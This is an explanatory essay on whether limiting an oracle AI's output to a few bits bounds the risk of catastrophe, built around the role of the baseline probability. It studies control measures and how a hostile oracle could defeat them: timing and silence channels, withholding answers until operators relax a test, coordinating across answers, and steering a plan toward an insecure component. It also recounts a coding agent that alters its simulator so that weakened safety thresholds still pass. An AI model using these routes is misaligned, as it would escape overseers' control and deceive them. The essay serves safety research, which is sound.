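# Do limits on an AI's output in bits protect against catastrophe? The dispute over baseline probabilities

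## What a limit in bits promises and where the baseline comes in

An advice-only AI, or oracle, answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do, so it affects the world only through the answers they read. The design appeals to researchers who fear that a very capable system with goals of its own would be dangerous if it could act directly. It still carries a risk, which they noticed early, because people who follow advice can carry out a plan they do not understand. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, granted that an oracle looks more benign than a machine that acts, but questioned whether it is, since its answers might themselves be dangerous.

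One way to narrow the gap is to limit the number of bits the system may send. This limit is its bit budget, k. A bit is the amount of information that cuts a set of possibilities in half. Learning that a playing card is red provides one bit, because it rules out half the pack. With k bits, the system can send any one of 2^k messages, so three bits can distinguish eight answers and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. The number of bits can also be fractional. For example, choosing from 100 answers takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits.

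If a system's output is limited to k bits, a theorem guarantees that the system, however clever, can make any outcome at most 2^k times as probable as it would be under random messages. For a catastrophe, such as the system's escape from human control or the death of most people, the probability under random messages is called the baseline probability, p. The theorem doesn't determine p, and how much protection the limit gives depends mostly on p. Three bits can raise a baseline of one in a billion to eight in a billion, which would worry few people, but they can also raise a baseline of 10% to 80%.

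### An oracle that picks from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gave the AI with limited output its usual name, the low-bandwidth oracle. The designers write a list of allowed answers, and the oracle picks one. It later receives a reward that depends on its answer and on what then happens in the world. In the paper's stock-market example, the list contains the companies on an exchange, and the implicit question is which share will do best over the next week. The reward ranges from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

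Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. They suppose that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one conceivable output would get it released, and that it would choose that output if it could. Safety then depends on excluding any such output from the answers it can give. In the most extreme version, the oracle may say only yes or no, and they judge it "highly unlikely" that either word would lead to its release. For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping every answer shorter than that.

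Short lists can still be useful. In 2019 Armstrong ran a competition, *Contest*, with $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to such systems. In his own example, a funder cannot tell which of a million possible projects to back. The oracle names one team, and the funder picks a second at random and funds both. The oracle earns its reward if the funder judges after a year that the oracle's team did better.

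"Highly unlikely", with no number attached, may be good enough for a yes/no oracle, but it isn't for the funder, because nobody can check a million names and certify that each one is harmless to back. Whether a name is harmless may also depend on facts that the oracle knows and the funder doesn't. The theorem uses a calculation that allows for some bad answers, so the funder doesn't have to find a list without any.

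### The per-message limit and its proof

The proof takes a few lines. Let w stand for the state of the world, in as much detail as anyone likes, and let c(m, w) be the probability that catastrophe follows if people in state w read message m. A hostile system that knows w will send whichever of the 2^k messages makes c(m, w) largest. None of these numbers is negative, so the largest of them cannot exceed their sum:

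largest c(m, w) ≤ sum of all c(m, w) = 2^k × average of c(m, w) over the messages

The average on the right is the probability of catastrophe in state w when the message is random. Averaging both sides over the possible states of the world turns this probability into p, so the probability of catastrophe under the hostile system is at most 2^k × p.

The argument does not depend on the system's intelligence or motives. It holds even if the system knows the readers' weaknesses, the flaws in their computers and next week's weather, because w includes all of that. The per-message limit applies to every message, so it caps the worst case directly.

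Statisticians use the same argument to guard against false findings, since an analyst who tries many hypotheses on the same data will eventually find one that fits by luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an algorithm that sees the whole data set and then returns one of a fixed number of outputs. If each output, fixed in advance, would be bad for at most a fraction β of data sets, then the output the algorithm chooses is bad with probability at most β times the number of outputs. The proof is the one-line argument above with the data set in place of the world, and it needs no assumption about how the data arose.

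In computer security, the adversary is an eavesdropper trying to guess a secret. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, measures a leak by how much an output raises the eavesdropper's chance of guessing right. He shows that the largest leak from a deterministic system, in bits, is the logarithm of the number of different outputs the eavesdropper could see.

In some worlds, a hostile system can reach the ceiling of 2^k × p. Suppose that catastrophe requires a ten-bit code, that the code differs from one state of the world to the next, and that the system knows it. A random ten-bit message matches the code with probability 1/1,024, but the system's message always matches it, so the probability of catastrophe rises to 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1. In a different world, where catastrophe is equally likely whatever the message, the system's choice changes nothing and the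 probability stays at p. The ceiling is therefore not a forecast, and a large value means only that the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee.

The same factor appears in a design that limits choice without limiting the length of messages. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley proposed a "quantilizer", which ranks possible actions by how well they serve its goal and then picks at random from the top fraction of some ordinary distribution of actions. Picking from the top tenth multiplies no action's probability by more than ten, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the ordinary distribution. For the top hundredth, it is at most a hundred times. These fractions correspond to limits of 3.3 and 6.6 bits. The messages therefore need not be equally likely to begin with, as long as the system gives no message more than 2^k times its probability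 in the reference distribution, meaning the messages with which its own are compared.

### Steering from a distance

A second derivation, from information theory, shows that a long chain of consequences gives the system no extra leverage. Readers, institutions and machines stand between an oracle's message and a catastrophe. Suppose each of them reacts to what reaches it in the same way whether the message came from the oracle or from the reference distribution. The KL divergence between the two sources is the log ratio of the oracle's probability for a message to the reference probability, averaged over the messages the oracle sends. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the eventual outcomes cannot be larger than this.

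To prove it, calculate the divergence for message and outcome taken together, in two ways. Starting from the message gives the divergence of the messages and nothing more, because the world's response to a given message is the same in both cases. Starting from the outcome gives the divergence of the outcomes plus a remainder that cannot be negative. Both routes reach the same total, so the divergence of the outcomes is the smaller number or at most an equal one. (If the system knows the state of the world, "message" has to mean the message together with that state, and the result still holds.)

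If the reference distribution is uniform over 2^k messages, no way of choosing among them can diverge from it by more than k bits. If a catastrophe has probability p under the baseline, making it certain requires log2(1/p) bits. A system limited to fewer bits cannot make it certain, however many steps lie between the system's output and the catastrophe.

Suppose an online game accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, and a player has an hour to try to make every character in the game fall dead at once. The player can send 36 million bits. If some sequence of inputs is certain to kill every character at once, then random inputs would do so with a probability of at least 2^-36,000,000. That probability is so small that the bound rules out almost nothing that anyone would care about. The bound also depends on using random inputs as the baseline, and the same formula sets no limit if the baseline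 is a player who never touches the keyboard.

The theorem's limit also doesn't depend on the size of the outcome. A short order can start a war if the armies are already standing ready. This is consistent with the theorem, because a random short order would then start the war fairly often.

### Break-even bits and tolerated risk

The budget at which the limit no longer rules out certain catastrophe is log2(1/p), here called the break-even bits. Designers will want to stop well short of it. If they can tolerate a risk r, they need 2^k × p to stay at or below r, which gives a budget of

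k ≤ log2(r/p)

The list of allowable answers must contain no more than r/p answers. The last column of the table uses an r of one in 10,000.

| Baseline probability p | Break-even bits | List length at break-even | Budget if r is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 | none |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 million | 6.6 bits (100 answers) |
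| 1 in a billion | 30 | 1 billion | 16.6 bits (100,000 answers) |

"None" here means that no limit in bits is low enough. If a random message has a one in 1,000 chance of causing catastrophe (p) and the tolerated risk is one in 10,000 (r), the formula gives minus 3.3 bits. Random messages already carry ten times the tolerated risk, so shortening the list of possible messages cannot make the output safe enough.

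Between the extremes, the baseline determines how many bits the AI can output before the theorem stops limiting the probability of catastrophe. From a baseline of 10%, a single yes/no answer raises the ceiling on that probability to 20%, three bits raise it to 80%, and four remove it. From a baseline of one in a billion, ten bits raise the ceiling to only about one in a million. In Armstrong's example, a funder lets the oracle choose among a million projects, which allows it 20 bits of output. If funding a project at random would lead to catastrophe one time in a billion, the ceiling is then one in 1,000, but with a baseline of one in a million the theorem no longer rules anything out.

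### What counts against the budget

Mestel's leak depends on how many different outputs the receiver could observe, and a bit budget has to be counted the same way. An oracle that may say yes, say no or stay silent has three outputs and can send 1.6 bits, so Armstrong and O'Rourke count the blank answer as a possible output. If the readers can also tell in which second of a minute a yes or no arrived, there are 120 distinguishable answers. Silence makes 121 outputs, so the supposed one-bit oracle can send 6.9 bits. Releasing every answer at a time fixed in advance prevents the timing from carrying information.

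Silence is a harder loophole to close, because people respond to it. *how to safely use an optimizer* proposes a way to get safe work out of an untrustworthy oracle. The operators demand answers that also pass a randomly chosen test, so that few dangerous answers qualify. The post warns that operators who get no answer will be tempted to relax the test and ask again. A deceptive system could hold back until they had relaxed it far enough, since it loses nothing by refusing and each refusal widens the set of answers it can give.

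Budgets also add up over a series of answers. Two answers, each from a list of 32, make 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, so two 5-bit answers total 10 bits. Dwork and colleagues prove that this holds even when each step depends on everything that came before, so it covers people who choose their next question based on the last answer. Twenty yes/no questions therefore use up the whole break-even budget for a one-in-a-million baseline, where p now means the probability of catastrophe if all twenty answers were random.

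Armstrong and O'Rourke give the warning with smaller numbers. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits but want a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second has arrived, the two oracles can together produce a dangerous message, even though each half would be safe on its own.

Their proposed remedy is to make the system's reward episodic. The designers settle the reward for each answer before anyone asks the next question, so that the system cares only about the answer it is giving. If this works, the limit gives a much lower bound on risk. For 1,000 yes/no answers, each with a baseline of one in a million, the total risk is at most 0.2%, because each answer can at most double its own baseline. This assumes that earlier answers do not happen to raise the baseline for later ones. If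 the system instead coordinates its answers over the whole series, it has 1,000 bits to work with and passes break-even at the twentieth answer.

It's unclear whether anyone can build a system with such short horizons. When Armstrong announced the work in a post called *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether he was assuming that the AI would play nice. Armstrong replied that the designers give the system its reward and can, in theory, define it to end with the episode. But a trained system may end up pursuing something other than that reward, in which case only a limit on the total number of bits it ever sends offers protection.

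### Why the dispute concerns very short answers

Ordinary prose uses up any plausible bit budget almost immediately. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per character, far less than random letters would, because much of each sentence is predictable from what precedes it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model's predictions to estimate 2.56 nats per token. A token is a fragment of text three or four characters long and a nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is also roughly one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used a method that needs no language model and found slightly lower values of 0.77 bits per character for human prose from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long-form prose by the language model GPT-5.

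A hundred words of English contain about 500 characters, or about 500 bits at one bit per character. For the limit to keep catastrophe from becoming certain, the baseline probability p would have to be below 2^-500, or roughly 10^-150. Using the figure of 0.74 bits per character lowers the count to 370 bits and raises the required baseline to about 10^-111, which is still too small to help. Both counts are low because they assume the system writes ordinary English. A system free to send any string of 500 letters and spaces could send almost 2,400 bits.

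Readers react to most paraphrases in the same way, so much of this information never affects their behaviour. But even if nine in ten bits have no effect, fifty remain, and p must still be below about 10^-15 for a single paragraph. The argument therefore can't justify a conversational assistant. It could only work for yes/no answers and short lists, requested rarely, where k is perhaps between one and twenty and the outcome depends on the size of p.

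One view is that the baseline probability p is tiny, because a catastrophe requires precise steering that random advice would almost never provide. *how to safely use an optimizer* takes this view, calling a plan to take over the world incredibly difficult to devise. A commenter on the same post replied that "failure is the default". This leads to the opposing view that p is moderate, because people left to themselves already make the mistakes a hostile system needs, and a few bits are enough to ensure that they make one. A third view is that a cap on average information, unlike a cap on every message, fails whatever the baseline, because a system can stay within the average and still send many bits on the one occasion that matters.

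## The view that catastrophes start from tiny probabilities

Causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction plausibly requires many steps to go right. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with four options, only one of which lets the plan continue. Random messages would get all twenty steps right with probability 4^-20, or 2^-40, about one in a trillion. A hostile oracle limited to ten bits can settle five of the steps, since each takes two bits, but the other fifteen still depend on luck. The probability of catastrophe rises to 2^-30, about one in a billion, which is exactly what the per-message limit allows.

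People who think baselines are tiny have something like this example in mind. But the remaining fifteen steps depend on luck only if nobody else is working on them, and readers who adopted the plan's goal would try to get those steps right.

### Why random behaviour looks safe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can pass on only an approximation of them, called the proxy objective. A very capable agent then chooses the policy, or way of behaving, whose outcomes score best on the proxy. The objective is consequentialist because it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them.

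Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected result of any uninformed policy, meaning one that carries no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The standard example is a neural network with random, untrained weights. They treat this value as the designer's position before deploying any AI. The primordial value is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment but pursues an uninformed objective, meaning one with no connection to what the designer wants. They set a threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

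Their example is a humanoid robot. If a random network controls it, the robot falls over and lies there, and it would need training to accomplish anything else, good or bad. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective instead does everything in its power to bring about whatever that objective rewards, and the result may look nothing like the present world.

They tell a similar story about a coding agent at an electricity company. An agent that acts at random may cause minor problems, but even writing a change that the company's engineers accept would take real skill. A very capable agent, in their story, has the goal of reducing the number of outages while passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages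 but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They therefore claim that "random or simple behavior is safe" under the conditions of the model, and that the danger comes from extraordinary competence.

The model, however, assumes that random behaviour is safe. The threshold for catastrophe cannot lie above the contemporary value, so the best uninformed policy is safe by definition. The contemporary value is also an average, and a high average is compatible with a sizeable chance of disaster. Outcomes in the model score between -1 and 1. With a contemporary value of 0.9, one run in ten could end at zero if all the others scored 1, and a baseline of 10% has a break-even budget of only 3.3 bits. The average alone would guarantee a baseline of one in a billion only if it lay within a billionth of the maximum. The evidence that p is tiny therefore comes from the robot and the power grid, not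 from the theorems.

### What the theorems bound

The main theorem is about bits that travel in the opposite direction, from the designer to the system. It gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that a proxy objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it without catastrophe. The minimum is a product of two factors:

(1 / attainability) × KL divergence

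Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome it aims at. The KL divergence compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and another that does so with a probability slightly above the primordial value. This divergence grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The attainability factor is included because the safe outcome the designer picked may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

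With a threshold of 0.5 and a second coin at 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues argue that real objectives would have to be far longer, because describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But picking out *some* safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the list stays about as long because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

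A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, is closer to a bit budget. Here the agent is penalized for its KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can pass on, the agent does better than the contemporary value for some proxy and some strength of penalty, provided only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they do.

This supports the hope that a small departure from harmless behaviour can be useful, but it is less reassuring about a hostile oracle. The proof uses a proxy that weakly reflects the designer's true preferences and is otherwise random noise, so the agent's errors are not directed against anyone. The theorem also gives no minimum for the improvement, which could be very small. The penalty applies to an average, so it does not cap each output as the per-message limit does.

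*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple model for calculating how hard a system must optimize before it finds a rare disaster. In one version, an agent multiplies the starting probability of each state of the world by e^(power × value), where power is how hard it optimizes and value is its own rating of that state, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches, which together have four possible settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three settings but gives the fourth, which causes a crash, the top score of 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, an agent with a power of 10 raises the probability of the crash from 25% to 70%.

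Thirty switches have about a billion settings. Suppose one setting causes a crash and is worth 1 to the agent, while every other setting is worth 0.9. A power of 10 raises the probability of the crash from one in a billion to less than three in a billion, and raising it to one half takes a power of about 208. If the fatal state is rare to begin with, an error in the agent's values that is fatal under strong optimization adds almost no risk under weak optimization.

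### Random acts and random goals

In the same model, an agent that competently pursues an arbitrary objective ends up at the primordial value, which is catastrophic by definition. The baseline probability of catastrophe is therefore high among competent outputs, even though it is tiny among random ones.

Marklund and colleagues quantify this gap in a toy model. Each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random attainable outcome. Suppose the two probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%. This can happen if many policies lead to the same few safe outcomes, just as countless ways of programming a robot leave it on the floor. (The toy model gets the same effect from infinite lists of policies and outcomes.) An agent with an arbitrary objective brings about whichever attainable outcome ranks highest under that objective. Since the ranking is unrelated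 to safety, the outcome is unsafe 99.9% of the time. If the reference distribution is random policies, p is one in 1,000 and the break-even budget is about ten bits. If it is capable agents pursuing random goals, p is already 0.999, so a limit offers no protection.

The right baseline probability for an oracle depends on who acts on its messages. Random motor commands make a robot fall over because they destroy its competence, but readers given a random item from a list of sensible proposals will still carry it out with all their skill. If the reader is a highly capable system that adopts the message as its goal, the baseline in the model is close to one.

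### A random test for good answers

The post mentioned earlier about getting safe work from an untrustworthy oracle uses a random draw from the acceptable answers as its baseline, rather than a random string. Let S be the set of acceptable answers, D the subset of S that is dangerous, and |S| and |D| their sizes.

The operators pick a random hash function, which scrambles any possible answer into a number from 0 to m - 1, and accept an answer only if its number is 0. Each answer passes with probability 1/m, so the test keeps about one answer in m. Blockchains use a similar trick, called proof of work, to make computers search for an input that meets an arbitrary condition. The operators can pick the function from a known family under which any two answers pass or fail independently of each other. This takes only a number of random bits proportional to the length of an answer, rather than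 a separate coin toss for every possible answer.

The safety argument uses the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are |D| dangerous answers and each passes with probability 1/m, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most |D|/m.

Suppose there are 2^100 acceptable answers, 2^20 of them (about a million) are dangerous, and m is 2^60. About 2^40 acceptable answers survive the test, and the chance that even one of them is dangerous is at most 2^-40, or less than one in a trillion. The chance that no acceptable answer survives is also below 2^-40. The oracle can then choose among the survivors for any reason, because almost certainly none of them is dangerous.

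This is the per-message limit in another form, because a choice among 2^40 survivors amounts to a budget of k = 40 bits. A random acceptable answer is dangerous with probability p = 2^20/2^100 = 2^-80, and multiplying this by 2^40 again gives 2^-40. The operators set the budget by choosing m, without writing out the list. The drawback is that an oracle with no shortcut through the hash function would have to find about 2^60 acceptable answers, more than a billion billion, before one passed.

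The result depends on |D|, the number of dangerous answers, which the operators do not know. The table varies only |D|, keeping |S| at 2^100 and m at 2^60.

| Dangerous answers | Baseline p | Dangerous survivors expected | Chance that a dangerous answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^-80 | 2^-40 | at most one in a trillion |
| 2^50 | 2^-50 | 2^-10 | at most 0.1% |
| 2^59 | 2^-41 | 0.5 | at most 50% |
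| 2^70 | 2^-30 | about 1,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 2^90 | 2^-10 | about a billion | practically certain |

In the fourth row, only one acceptable answer in a billion is dangerous, but a hostile oracle will still almost certainly have one to send. A larger m would help there, but it would hardly help in the last row, where m would have to rise to 2^100 to bring the risk down to 0.1%. The test would then leave about one acceptable answer on average, and may well leave none.

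### Are dangerous answers rare among good ones?

The post argues that D must be far smaller than S, but does not prove it. Its reasoning is that an answer is dangerous only if something has optimized it heavily for a goal other than the operators' own, and that heavily optimized answers are rare. This draws on a measure of optimization proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which counts how many possible results would serve a goal at least as well as the one achieved. The smaller their share of all possible results, the more optimization the achieved result required. The author is not fully convinced by the measure.

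The premise is believable for some tasks. A commenter worried that an AI writing software could insert a backdoor that depends on a particular way of writing the code, a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. The author replied that such backdoors should be very rare among all the valid ways of writing the program. If each condition holds for one valid program in 1,000, independently of the others, all three hold for one in a billion. Another commenter thought formally verified mathematical proofs were a suitable use, because the operators could set m so high that the oracle had only a couple of bits of choice about which proof to give.

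The difficulty of devising a plan for taking over the world is weaker evidence than it seems that such plans are rare. A search is easy when good answers are common and the searcher can also recognize them. Half of the shares on an exchange will beat the median next week, for example, but it is hard to name one with confidence. Nobody can test a plan for taking over the world before trying it, so people might find working plans very hard to devise even if they were fairly common.

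Dangerous answers also have to be rare among the answers that accomplish the task. Suppose one string in 2^80 describes a way to take over the world. If only one string in 2^70 accomplishes the task, and every takeover plan does accomplish it, then one acceptable answer in 1,024 is dangerous. A harder task, with fewer acceptable answers, would make that fraction larger. For nearly any act large enough to decide the world's future, one commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare among the successful ones, since such acts usually involve deploying technology that could itself take over the world. The author largely accepts this limit and would not ask an AI in charge of a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips.

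The proportion also depends on how the answers are written. If answers have a fixed length and can contain filler, a plan that is ten bits shorter than another has about 1,024 times as many padded versions, so short dangerous plans would take up a disproportionate share of S. Cross and colleagues face the same difficulty. They prove that catastrophic objectives exist close to good ones, but acknowledge that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic one. To estimate that, they would need a probability distribution over objectives. The natural candidate favours simple objectives, but changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can make any given objective as likely or unlikely as one likes.

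Operators might try to measure |D| directly. A footnote in the post suggests asking the oracle for answers they believe to be dangerous, lowering m until it finds one, and throwing the answers away. If the oracle first found one at an m of around 2^20, there would be roughly a million dangerous answers. But an untrustworthy oracle could withhold answers here too. The method also needs people who can recognize a dangerous answer, and if they could do so reliably, they would have less use for the random test.

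Finally, D contains only answers optimized to be dangerous. It leaves out neutral plans that are unsafe anyway, which critics of the tiny-baseline view believe are common.

### Keys and leaks

The same reasoning works very well in cryptography. A key is a secret string of random bits, and an attacker guessing it is in the same position as Mestel's eavesdropper, so λ leaked bits raise the chance of success by a factor of at most 2^λ. An attacker without the leak could guess the leaked bits and be right with probability 2^-λ. So any attack that succeeds with probability q after the leak would have succeeded with probability at least q/2^λ before it.

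*On Recent Advances in Key Derivation via the Leftover Hash Lemma* (Skorski, 2014) considers a 128-bit key. An attacker guesses the key with probability 2^-128, and leaking ten bits raises this to at most 2^-118, or about 3 in 10^36. In terms of the per-message limit, k is 10 and the break-even budget is 128 bits, so the leak hardly matters.

In *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, Dodis and Yu (2012) prove a more general version for keys that are not perfectly random. If no key is more than 2^d times as likely as it would be if chosen perfectly at random, no guessing attack succeeds more than 2^d times as often as it would against a perfectly random key. The one-line proof is essentially the same as the one for the per-message limit.

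One of their examples is a scheme for authenticating messages. The sender uses both halves of a key to calculate a tag that shows the message is genuine. If the key has 256 bits, an attacker who has seen one tagged message can forge another with probability 2^-128. Forging a message doesn't require guessing the whole key, so the baseline depends on half the key's length. For an oracle, too, p depends on the easiest way to cause a catastrophe, however many bits it would take to describe a complicated one.

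The protection disappears when the attacker already has a good chance of succeeding by guessing. Dodis and Yu consider the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. An attacker who has to decide which of two messages was sent can only guess, and will be right half the time. But if the first bit of the key is always 0 and the two messages differ in their first bit, the attacker is right every time, even if the key is a million bits long. Cryptographers describe this as a jump in the attacker's advantage over guessing from 0 to 1/2, but the probability of success only rises from 1/2 to 1, which is the doubling that one bit allows. The long key makes the baseline probability of guessing the whole key tiny, but the attacker only has to choose between two messages, and the baseline for that is one half.

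Whether a limit on leaked bits also limits the loss of unpredictability depends on how unpredictability is measured. *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy* (Krenn, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2014) studies the rule that leaking k bits about a secret lowers its randomness by at most k bits. The rule holds for the standard measures of randomness and for some that account for the attacker's limited computing power. But the paper shows that it fails in general for one measure of the second kind, HILL entropy, which counts a secret as random if no feasible computation can tell it apart from something truly random. The rule still holds when unpredictability means being hard to guess, which is closer to the case of an oracle trying to bring about one particular event.

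### What could play the part of key length

Cryptographers know that the baseline is 2^-128 because they draw the key at random from a known number of possible values, exactly one of which is right. Skorski notes that a designer who expects 20 bits to leak can compensate by starting with 20 more bits of randomness. The schemes in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* can tolerate leaks of any size, though the key has to be very long compared with the leak.

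The weaknesses of institutions, computers and human bodies don't come from a known distribution, and nobody knows how many different outputs could exploit them. The number of such outputs can matter more than the length of any one. For example, a system might have 1,000 accounts, each protected by a random ten-bit password. An attacker who needs every password must guess 10,000 bits. An attacker who needs a particular user's password has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it. An attacker who needs only one account, no matter whose, and can try a single password on all of them has a 62% chance of getting in. The tiny-baseline view assumes that catastrophe is like the first case, but the mathematics would be just as valid if it were like the third.

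The random test in the post contains something like a key, since the operators draw the hash function themselves and know m exactly. But the bound of |D|/m also depends on |D|, which the operators don't know, whereas cryptographers know that there is only one right key.

People can also add real keys to the world, such as a random 40-bit code that opens a store of dangerous pathogens. If there were no way around the lock, a random message would have about a one in a trillion chance of containing the code, so the per-message limit would protect the store well, even against an oracle that knew the code. But the lock would not prevent disasters that don't involve the store. If random messages lead to such a disaster once in 1,000 times, the break-even budget for catastrophe as a whole is at most ten bits, however long the code is.

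## The view that catastrophes start from moderate probabilities

People who think the baseline is moderate worry about disasters that don't require a hard-to-guess key. They believe ordinary plans already go badly wrong a noticeable fraction of the time, so a hostile system would only have to make failure more likely.

### Failure as the default

In March 2024, Simon Fischer published *how to safely use an optimizer*, the post that proposes the random test for answers. His safety argument assumes that an answer is dangerous only if something has optimized it to be dangerous. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, disputed this assumption in two comments. Fischer was guarding against what Gwern called sins of commission, the harmful things an oracle puts into a plan. Gwern thought sins of omission, the precautions a plan leaves out, were if anything the larger threat.

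Computer security is Gwern's main example. Nobody gets a secure system by default, because a single gap can undo all the other precautions. If a plan has fifty points at which security could fail, and people get each one right 98% of the time, all fifty hold in only 36% of such plans. The same multiplication made the attacker's twenty-step plan for causing a disaster very unlikely to succeed. Here it makes the defense likely to fail, because the defender is the one who needs every step to go right.

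Gwern tells a story in which operators ask an oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer. They read every version closely, examine the system's internal workings and find no plot, because there isn't one. The plan calls for a large computation on rented servers but doesn't say to change a default password. Within a day, outsiders have copied the oracle from its backups, removed its safety training and shared it with thousands of people. When the operators ask what went wrong, the oracle tells them that the mistake was predictable but had nothing to do with curing cancer. Gwern also points to real models from Facebook and Mistral that leaked without any scheming by an AI. Their new users then removed the safety measures.

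Fischer accepted the distinction but thought eliminating sins of commission was still very useful, since it removes the superintelligent adversary. That leaves human attackers and accidents, which he considered much easier to guard against. In the cancer story, the operators could keep the oracle on a machine with no internet connection and carry out the plan on another. Gwern answered that people would once have been wary of connecting language models to the internet too, and then they did it. Fischer agreed completely. He wrote that his method doesn't solve global coordination, but might help if people managed to coordinate or if the first group with a superintelligent system were able to be extra careful.

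However, the probability of catastrophe in Gwern's story depends on what people do with the leaked copies as well as on the chance of a leak. If half of all plans would leak the oracle and one leak in 100 led to catastrophe, p would be 0.5% and the break-even budget would be 7.6 bits. Gwern expects "eager beavers" to turn a leak into a catastrophe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the claim about passwords.

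A more recent paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), offers some support for Fischer. It considers systems trained to make predictions, and starts with the predictors that random initial settings would produce. It claims that only a small fraction of these would give outputs that keep a harmful plan viable, since a random predictor is very unlikely to be able to achieve a complex and dangerous goal. Training might still favour the dangerous ones, so the paper groups predictors by the size of their errors, argues that dangerous ones are rare in every group, and then bounds how far training can concentrate on them. According to the paper, this concentration should be small because of a property called consequence-invariance, which roughly means that training takes no account of a prediction's effects.

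If this is right, a hostile predictor is unlikely. But the oracle in Gwern's story has no harmful plan to keep viable, so the paper's argument doesn't make that story less likely.

### One bit at a decisive point

In a second comment, Gwern supposed that the oracle is slightly malicious after all. Another commenter, Lucius, had pointed out that an oracle can send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 questions. Gwern argued that a single bit could do a lot of damage if ordinary plans were already risky.

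Suppose the plan has to use one of two standard components. Both are respectable choices, but one comes with insecure default settings that users often fail to change. In Gwern's example, the secure component gives the oracle no chance of getting out, and the insecure one almost certainly lets it out. An impartial oracle that chose by coin toss would get out about half the time. A hostile oracle recommends the insecure component every time, gives true reasons, and gets out almost every time.

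Asking for more plans doesn't protect the operators. If they request 24, an oracle that tossed a coin for each would choose the insecure component in all of them only about once in 17 million tries. But operators who don't know the choice should be random will take the agreement as a sign that the component is better. Whichever plan they then carry out will have the same flaw.

A commenter on *how to safely use an optimizer* objected that Gwern had given the oracle an important bit rather than a random one. Under Fischer's test, an oracle with a one-bit choice gets two complete answers that happened to pass, and it can send either or stay silent, so it cannot pick one feature of a plan and adjust it freely. Fischer agreed and remarked that measuring optimization in bits is a lot more subtle than it first appears.

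Suppose half of all acceptable answers are dangerous. Two random answers are both safe a quarter of the time, so the oracle has a dangerous one to send with probability 75%, compared with nearly 100% in Gwern's example. If only 1% of acceptable answers are dangerous, the probability is 1 - 0.99^2, or about 2%. For n random answers, the formula is

1 - (1 - p)^n

| Share of acceptable answers that are dangerous (p) | Choice of 2 (1 bit) | Choice of 8 (3 bits) | Choice of 1,024 (10 bits) |
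|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% | practically certain |
| 10% | 19% | 57% | practically certain |
| 1% | 2% | 7.7% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 64% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 8 in a million | 0.1% |

In this example, the hostile oracle needs only one or two extra bits under Fischer's random test, although the commenter thought that control over the choice of component would correspond to far more than one bit. When half of the answers are dangerous, choosing among four (two bits) gives the oracle a dangerous one 94% of the time, and choosing among ten (3.3 bits) does so 99.9% of the time. The test gives much better protection when dangerous answers are rare.

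Gwern and Fischer can both accept the per-message limit. With two possible messages, the probability of a dangerous answer is at most 2p, where p is the baseline probability. That maximum is 100% if half of the answers are dangerous and 2% if one in 100 is. Gwern noted that if Fischer's assumptions were right, one bit would be orders of magnitude too little to cause a noticeable problem. The two disagree about p because Gwern counts neutral plans that fail through neglect as dangerous, while Fischer counts only answers that something has optimized to do harm.

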